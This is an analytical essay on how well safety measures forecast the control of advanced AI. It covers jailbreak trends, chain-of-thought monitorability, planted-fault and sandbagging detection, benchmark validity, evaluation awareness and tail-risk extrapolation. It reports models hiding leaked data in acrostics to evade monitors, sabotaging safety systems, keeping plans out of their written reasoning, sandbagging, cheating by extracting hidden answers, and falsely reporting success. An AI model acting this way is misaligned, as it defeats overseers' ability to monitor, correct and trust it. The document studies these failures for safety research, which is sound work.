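Testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The report it announced, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, draws on tests going back to November 2023, but this comparison has only two data points. AISI's testers also found some way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

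At $150 an hour, a jailbreak that takes an expert six hours costs $900, which would deter a casual attacker but not a criminal group. Expert hours may also be becoming a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software can search for jailbreaks, a large number of expert hours no longer implies a large cost to the attacker.

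OpenAI reports how often attacks succeed rather than how long they take. The testing company Gray Swan collected 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. On these attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

Such comparisons can make the newer model look more robust than it is. OpenAI built one of its jailbreak tests from prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly. If two equally robust models each fail on a different random 10% of all possible prompts, and a tester tries only the prompts that defeat the first, the second will look about ten times as robust. OpenAI partly guards against this by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it didn't use in training. It also runs adaptive attackers, which give a fairer comparison because they change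 their approach in response to each model's answers.

### Monitorability

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra claims that the model is better aligned than Sol but admits that it is harder to monitor. Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a second model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. This monitoring could be one of the best ways to catch a system that behaves well only when it has to.

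To measure monitorability, OpenAI gives a model a task, has a monitor answer a question about what the model did, and compares the answer with the truth. In a coding task, the question might be whether the model cheated to pass the tests. The score is roughly the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

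Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, whether the monitor saw only the chain of thought or the actions as well. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less and often left out evidence that the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of the same length, the gap narrowed and almost closed on several tests, but it remained on two. In one of those two, planted information about a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion.

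The monitor did better on Astra than on Sol when it saw only actions, because Astra was worse at hiding leaks. In one task, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Sol hid them in subtle places such as acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous blocks of code. The monitor may do worse on a later model that hides leaks better.

A related measure, controllability, is how often a model can shape its reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. In reasoning chains of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), GPT-5.5 succeeded in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. The odds of success rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and about eightfold from Sol to Astra. Another eightfold rise would take the rate above 90%. When asked not to reason about a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden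 desk and then answered correctly. A model that can do this could in principle keep its plans out of its reasoning.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a task requires inside unrelated text, so the danger may be limited to tasks it can do without writing out any reasoning. But the range of such tasks is growing. OpenAI cites an AISI estimate that the tasks a model can complete without written reasoning may now be about ten times as long as before.

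OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the change. It has promised not to accept further decline beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, predicts that within a year the method will very probably stop working for the purpose developers now use it for. Some critics blame Astra's "looped" architecture, which lets a model do more computation between written words by passing information through the same layers repeatedly. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture didn't cause the rise in controllability. Several experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody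 could read their models' reasoning at all.

### Finding planted faults

With all these measures, nobody knows how much misbehaviour the testers missed. One remedy is to plant faults in models and see whether testers who don't know what the faults are can find them. If they find 15 of 20, their detection rate is 75%, and a forecaster can use that rate to interpret a search that finds nothing. Suppose she gives a new model a 20% chance of having a serious fault. If testers with a 75% detection rate find nothing, her estimate should fall to 0.2 × 0.25 / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8), or about 6%. With a detection rate of 25%, it would fall only to about 16%.

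In 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only query the model, without access to its internals or training data. Four teams and one fault are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, but the result suggests that outside testers with limited access will miss things that a developer could find.

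AISI has run a similar exercise for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It tried ten detection methods, but the searchers couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Astra can also sandbag when told to, without alerting monitors built to catch sandbagging.

Testers can instruct a model to misbehave instead of training a fault into it. OpenAI told Astra to do real coding work while secretly sabotaging a safety system, for example by disabling its monitoring, then removed the instruction from the record before the monitor read it. Monitors that saw only the reasoning missed much more of Astra's sabotage than of Sol's. A sensitive monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly all of Astra's sabotage. Astra had some success against the production system, where sabotage counted as caught only if it triggered an alert urgent enough to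 page the security team.

No one has repeated a planted-fault test in the same form on successive generations of models, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. A fault that researchers trained in over a few days could leave clearer traces than one that developed over months of training, and a model instructed to sabotage may conceal it less thoroughly than one that does so without being told to.

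### Automated safety research

Some of the most encouraging evidence of 2026 is about how quickly researchers can fix known faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a small model and received a score. The best-scoring method for each problem also improved behaviour on a separate test the agents had never seen.

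On each of three to five tests, the new method was scored by the share of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests scores 40%, while an ordinary average would give it 57%. A method that makes no progress on any one test scores zero overall, so an agent can't succeed by improving results on only the easy tests.

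Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the winning score. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a random error of 3 points, the top method would look about 8 points better than it was.

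A problem counted as "mitigated" may still be partly present. Most of the experiments used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, though the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, agents worked for a week on two larger models, one with 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten problems together. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by secretly using data from the tests, and excluded those runs.

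The result is mainly evidence about problems that people can already measure. An agent needs a score to improve, and nobody has a reliable score for whether a superintelligence is hiding its aims. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to check, so automated work on them could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system. That objection is much weaker for the ten problems, because tests can show whether a fix works. But I would be wrong to count the ten successes as ten pieces of evidence that automated researchers could solve vaguer problems.

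The study also suggests that spending may become a poor measure of effort on safety. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. If agents take over much of this work, spending could fall even as the amount of research rises.

### Comparing safety with capability

To judge whether safety is keeping up with capability, a forecaster should choose one test for each, keep using the same two tests, and compare how much the results change per year.

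On AISI's December 2025 figures, safeguards were improving several times faster than capability. The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year (2<sup>12/8</sup>). The time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose 40-fold between model generations, which is 40 times a year if the generations were a year apart and about 12 times a year if they were 18 months apart.

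The conclusion is weakly supported, because one comparison can't show whether the increase will continue. A developer that adds a good filter to a model that had none may get a 40-fold improvement only once. The capability trend was based on more models, and in May 2026 AISI reported that the doubling time had shortened and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. A doubling time of four months would mean eightfold growth a year. A faster rate of improvement also doesn't mean that safeguards are good enough, since skilled attackers still get through them in an afternoon.

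Tests with a maximum score also can't show further progress once a model reaches it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into and that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over in every completed run. A jump from 0% to 100% doesn't give a usable yearly rate. Forecasters can instead track the time or cost of a success, which still varies. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

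Safety gains and capability growth are easier to compare when both are measured in the same unit, such as the number of serious incidents. Astra's 34 flags in 54,218 tasks come to about 630 per million tasks, compared with about 1,350 for Sol. If people give Astra three times as many tasks because it is more capable, the total number of flags rises by about 40% even though the rate has halved. Longer tasks and more powerful tools could also make each incident worse.

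Safety scores show a trend only if the tests stay the same. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because it revises its policies, graders and data. For Astra, it went from tracking six categories of misbehaviour to eleven, and dropped two older tests that recent models had maxed out. A trend drawn from the headline figures in successive cards would partly reflect these revisions. When OpenAI has run an older and a newer model on the same test, it is safer to compare the two scores in the newer card.

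Models must also be tested under the same settings for their results to be comparable. AISI tested Astra with its cyber classifiers off, so the 29.2% result is a poor guide to how often the public version would complete an attack. AISI has also found that letting agents use more computing power changes how capable they appear and how fast capability seems to grow. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, Sol caused harm such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak in 18.8% of runs without a written policy on when to ask the user first, and in 8.0% with one. Astra's rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. Comparing Sol without the policy to Astra with it would show a sixfold improvement, but ordinary users get the policy by default, and the like-for-like improvement for them was less than threefold.

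## Testing whether a measure tracks safety

When two models take the same safety test under the same settings, the one with the better score may be no safer. It may be more capable, or it may have recognised the test. The test may also leave out the failures that matter most. Forecasters should check for these problems before extending a trend, because a flaw that hardly affects a comparison of two current models can dominate a projection to much stronger ones.

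### Independence from capability

If a safety test mostly measures capability, its scores will improve for as long as models become more capable, whatever happens to safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to detect such tests. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of dozens of language models on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the benchmarks on the same scale.
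2. Combine each model's 12 results into one capability score. This is a weighted sum, and the weights are those that spread the models out as widely as possible (statisticians call it the first principal component). For 26 chat models, this one number captured about 71% of the variation in the results.
3. Rank the models by capability and again by their results on a safety benchmark, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

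The rank correlation is 1 − 6S / (n³ − n), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Then S is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.4 low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a 0.8 correlation with capability looks much like another capability test.

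Some of their results for chat models are below. A higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Oversight, through questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
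| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the benchmarks they examined closely followed capability. They consider the weapons benchmark safe from safetywashing, because a developer can't improve its score by building a bigger model. But a forecaster who already follows capability would learn little from this benchmark, since its scores have a correlation of −0.88 with capability and can largely be predicted from it.

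These figures are dated, since they come from models from 2024 or earlier. The models ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, and such a wide range tends to produce high correlations, much as almost any skill correlates with height among people aged 2 to 20. On the same benchmarks, the correlations might be much weaker among this year's leading models.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways. Its correlation with accuracy on one large benchmark was 0.955 when they used the Brier score, but 0.20 when they used calibration error alone. The Brier score adds p(1 − p) to the squared calibration error, where p is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% is perfectly calibrated,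 but scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time and always says 85% is underconfident, yet it gets a much better (lower) score of 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06.

Later work has found no single relationship between capability and safety. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more closely related to capability than to other benchmarks with the same label. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability.

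Small samples explain some of the disagreement. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared benchmarks for AI agents. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A correlation of that size from only seven models is therefore weak evidence.

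One objection to this check is that some real safety gains come with capability. For example, a more capable agent is less likely to delete the wrong folder. Ren and colleagues accept that capable systems have fewer random accidents, but reply that safety researchers should work on problems that won't go away as models grow. That is sensible advice for someone deciding what to fund, but a forecaster wants to know whether people will be able to control a system, and a safety property that reliably improves with capability is easier to forecast.

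So she shouldn't discard a measure just because it follows capability, but should ask why it does. ETHICS scores rose because more capable models know more about moral norms, but in the same study, more capable models were also more inclined to flatter the user, so knowing the right answer didn't make them act on it. She can also compare a new model's safety score with the score she would expect from its capability. If past models gained 2 points on a safety test for each point of capability, and a new one gains 10 points of capability and 26 on the test, she would expect 20 of those 26 points from capability alone. The other 6 may reflect better safety methods.

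### Coverage and meaning

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks. Of these, 170 test only for known risks with prepared triggers, such as a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of known risks, five cover problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but rarely treat as safety issues, and two look for failures that nobody anticipated. The reviewers sorted the benchmarks by hand and call the counts indicative. The counts also weight every benchmark equally, regardless of how widely it is used. The small number that look for unanticipated failures is unsurprising, since a fixed test needs something to test for. But forecasters of superintelligence most need to know about unanticipated failures, and good results on the 170 benchmarks provide little evidence about them.

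Most benchmarks also report only how often a model fails. Of the 210, 166 reduce safety to a pass rate, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. Yu and colleagues recommend weighting failures by how often people make the request in real life:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Its failure rate was therefore about seven times as high for sexual content (15.2%) as for self-harm (2.2%). But self-harm made up 0.05% of real requests in their data and sexual content 5.93%, so the formula gives about 11 failures per million requests for self-harm and 9,000 for sexual content, about 800 times as many. (Their published table has a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the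 formula.) Weighting by severity as well could reverse the order, because one bad answer about self-harm might lead to a death.

Yu and colleagues also want benchmark designers to state which risks they leave out, which only 72 of the 210 benchmarks do. They also recommend justifying severity scales, reporting uncertainty, recording the exact model version and prompts, taking test cases from real use, and revising the benchmark with the people the harms affect. The most useful recommendation for forecasting comes from engineering, where designers multiply an expected load by a safety factor. A forecaster can treat a 0.5% failure rate in a test as a lower bound and plan for 5%, to allow for what the test missed. The factor of ten is a judgement, though, and nobody has the data to choose a factor for superintelligence.

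A benchmark's name can mislead readers about what it measures. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often rank models quite differently, and that a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. One question in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that developers publish.

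Calculating what a useless model would score is a quick way to find some of these faults. R-Judge, a benchmark examined by Wang and colleagues, asks models to label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its main score is the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records the model catches and the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. A model that always answers "unsafe" gets 100% and 52.7%, for a score of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

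AgentHarm has a related fault. It gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B scored as the safest of 18 models, but it was also one of the weakest, so incompetence may explain some of its score.

### Evaluation awareness

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that mentions of being in a test, a sign of evaluation awareness, rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run.

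Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, testers will see a misbehaviour rate of 5% × (1 − *a*). When *a* rises from 2% to 20.6%, the observed rate falls from 4.9% to 4.0%. If *a* reaches 90%, the observed rate falls to 0.5%, but users would still see misbehaviour in 5% of cases.

Mentions can understate awareness, since a model may recognise a test without writing it down. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) therefore asked twelve models directly whether records of AI conversations and agent sessions came from tests. The models answered up to five questions about each of 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition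 gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

These scores measure how well a model can recognize a test when asked, so they don't show how often it considers whether it is being tested unprompted. Ratings also vary with which model wrote the record. This accounted for about 11% of the variation in one experiment, where every model rated records written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Using the same questions for every model understated some models' awareness by up to 0.08. If a forecaster corrects a safety score for evaluation awareness, the correction is therefore uncertain too.

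Even the direction of the correction is unclear. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that developers shouldn't simply suppress all mentions of testing, because a model can frame a test in several ways that affect its behavior differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, similarly concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

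The most useful evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested. Li and colleagues cite several in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and safety-relevant behaviour changed. If suppressing those signals raises a model's misbehaviour rate from 1% to 6%, 6% is probably the better starting point for a forecast, though an imperfect one, because interfering with a model's internals may disturb other things too.

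### When cheating distorts the measure

Misbehaviour can also corrupt measures of capability. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

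The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts. If they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40. If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, but METR loses all its data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

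None of the three rules is right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability, while counting it as a success can overstate it. Under the usual rule, a model that cheats more looks less capable. A forecaster who compares progress in safety with growth in the time horizon could then conclude that safety is catching up when models are just cheating more. METR used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

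METR found the open cheating partly reassuring because, if OpenAI could detect and report this much misbehaviour, it would probably also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR adds that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.) The reassurance is rather weak, since catching careless cheats doesn't show that anyone would catch a careful one. The warning is already relevant to Astra, which misbehaved less than Sol on most of OpenAI's tests but was harder to monitor. The lower rates alone can't show whether Astra behaves better or hides more of its misbehaviour.

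### From the proxy to the target

Every measure of whether people can control a superintelligence is a proxy, because nobody can safely test this directly by giving such a system the chance to seize power. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers a plan in which AI agents research whether the next, stronger agents are safe, and those agents then do the same for their successors. Each stage produces an estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. The paper argues that this estimate could be confident and badly wrong even if the agents doing the research don't sabotage it.

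This could happen, for example, if an agent running a study misjudges what the proxy shows. The agent might put a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being studied. Reviewers might not look for this mistake because a human researcher would be unlikely to make it. Training agents to produce work that reviewers approve of could make such errors harder to find, because the mistakes the agents still make will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice.

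The estimate can also be wrong if the studies share an assumption, even when every study is sound. Suppose a developer starts with a 30% probability that its next agent is scheming, and the agent then passes ten studies. An honest agent would pass every study, and a scheming one would pass each study half the time. If the studies are independent, the odds of scheming fall by a factor of 2<sup>10</sup>, from 0.43 to 0.0004, or about 1 in 2,400.

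Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, any agent would pass every study. A scheming agent would then pass all ten with probability 0.9 / 1,024 + 0.1, or about 10%. The probability of scheming falls only to about 4%, a hundred times higher than the first answer. A thousand more studies that rely on the same theory would leave it at about 4%.

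The calculation shows a real danger, but it would apply equally to ten studies by people. The paper gives several reasons to expect agents to do worse. Agents share training data and often the same weights, so their errors may be more alike, and they can produce more research than anyone has time to check. These reasons are plausible, but the paper reports no experiment comparing agents with people. Its examples of current errors include Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat in 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reporting success in 29% of samples. People caught those errors, but the paper's argument is about errors that go unnoticed.

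Alignment research has some of the safe feedback that lets other sciences correct their mistakes, though the paper argues that it lacks this. OpenAI found incidents by monitoring its own staff's use of Sol, and researchers can revise a test that failed to predict such incidents. They can't do this for misbehavior that a system would attempt only once it was strong enough to succeed. Chen and colleagues' automated fixes also worked on tests the agents had never seen, which shows that gains on one proxy can carry over to another but isn't evidence that they carry over to the target.

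Researchers could test the argument on finished projects whose results appeared after an agent's training ended. The agent would read the early evidence and give a probability for each result. If its 95% forecasts came true only 70% of the time, the worry would be well founded. Until someone runs such tests on a large scale, a forecaster can list the assumptions that a group of studies shares and estimate the chance that each is false. She can then work out how low the risk could go if every study succeeded, as in the example above, and keep her estimate from falling below that level.

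### A checklist applied to one measure

OpenAI's replay of real coding tasks from its staff, in which a monitor flags misbehaviour by Astra and Sol, is one of the more realistic measures available. The same questions apply to any other measure.

| Question | Answer for the replayed coding tasks |
|---|---|
| Does the score follow capability? | Unknown. Two models are too few for a correlation, so OpenAI would have to replay the tasks with many more. |
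| What would a useless model score? | A perfect result, because a model that does nothing gets no flags. Readers also need to know how many tasks each model completed. |
| What does the test leave out? | Work other than coding, users outside OpenAI, and differences in severity, since every flag counts the same. |
| Can the model recognise the test? | Probably less easily than most, because the tasks are real, but the simulated software may give it away. Testers could ask models to tell replays from live sessions. |
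| Could misbehaviour improve the score? | Yes, if the model hides it from the monitor. Testers could add known cases of misbehaviour and count how many the monitor catches. |
| How far is the proxy from the target? | Very far. The replays show unwanted actions by a coding assistant, and the target is people's ability to stop a system that far exceeds them. |

With these answers, a forecaster could use the flags to predict how often OpenAI's next model will misbehave in similar coding work, if she gives a wide range. To use them to predict whether superintelligence can be controlled, she would need a separate argument linking the flags to control, and more replays can't provide it.

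## Forecasting failures that testing has not shown

A developer runs 10,000 tests of a new model and sees no serious failure. Suppose the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the model fails with probability p each time, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or about 3/n

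After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, which allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that will fail hundreds of thousands of times. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

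The bound is so weak partly because each test counts only as a pass or a fail. A model's answers are partly random, so a query it handles safely once may still have a small chance of going wrong. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it chose the most likely word at every step. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A tester who knows each query's chance of a bad answer can see how close the model came to failing and extrapolate from that.

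### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a test of perhaps 1,000 queries to predict how bad the worst of 100,000 will be. Their method has five steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can sample many answers, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly.
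2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and can take any value, so an extrapolated score always converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.
3. Rank the queries by score. With m queries, the i-th highest score has an estimated tail share of S = i/(m + 1), the fraction of all possible queries that would score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
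5. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

(The formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign in front of b.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many random values approaches one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel, whose upper tail is a straight line in step 4. They justify this by analogy with the scaling laws for training and by the fit to their data, but nobody has proved that language models must behave this way.

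In an invented example with 999 test queries, the highest score has a tail share of 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest has a tail share of 1 in 100. The worst query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, and the tenth worst has a 1 in a million chance. Their scores are −2.22 and −2.63. If all ten points lie exactly on a line, these two determine it, with a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.5, so ψ = −(11.5 − 19.5)/(−5.68) = −1.41, and p is about 1 in 60.

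| Number of queries | Score of the worst | Its chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (from the test) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

If the developer had taken only one answer per query, the chance of seeing a harmful answer in the test would have been well under 1%. But the forecast depends on very few points. If the worst test query had a chance of 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the points still lay on a line, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1 in 60 to 1 in 340.

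A model can also be dangerous even when no single query looks risky. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this aggregate risk and the share of queries whose chance of a harmful answer exceeds a chosen threshold.

They tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of those that used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about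 250, for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method, so it erred on the safe side more often.

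In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, no test query worked more than half the time but a later query did, and the method predicted this in 75% of those cases. They also tested the method on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. Its average error in forecasting the worst case was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when the test had not already shown the behaviour, which is when a forecast is most useful.

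These forecasts extended over about three orders of magnitude at most, because Jones and colleagues had to run the larger set of queries to check them. A billion uses is six orders of magnitude more than a test of 1,000 queries. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. In many lakes in summer, the temperature drops sharply at a certain depth, which can't be predicted from shallow readings, and forecasts of model behavior could miss a similarly abrupt change.

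In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that something similar can happen with language models. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set of 2,050 prompts, only about eight times as many.

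Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to several causes. The top scores vary by chance, which usually makes the forecast too high, and the tail may curve away from the line in either direction. Real use may also include a rare kind of query that the test set lacks, which makes the forecast too low. If one query in 50,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of including none, but a billion queries in real use will include about 20,000.

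Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and trained the model to reduce the gap between the forecast and the highest actual scores. In a game where a model must never reveal a password, this cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold and lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training against that risk directly. This is useful because people can prepare for failures they can predict. But the training set must already include the rare kinds of input, so the method probably won't help with kinds nobody has thought of.

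### Estimating small probabilities cheaply

The first of Jones and colleagues' five steps requires many samples when a behaviour is rare. A tester needs about 10,000 samples of a single query to expect one answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Jones and colleagues therefore mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which leaves out the other ways a model could give the same information.

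Angell and colleagues use a cheaper technique called importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model, sample k answers from it, and correct for the difference between the two models:

estimated risk = (1/k) × the sum of h × P(answer, original model) / P(answer, unsafe model)

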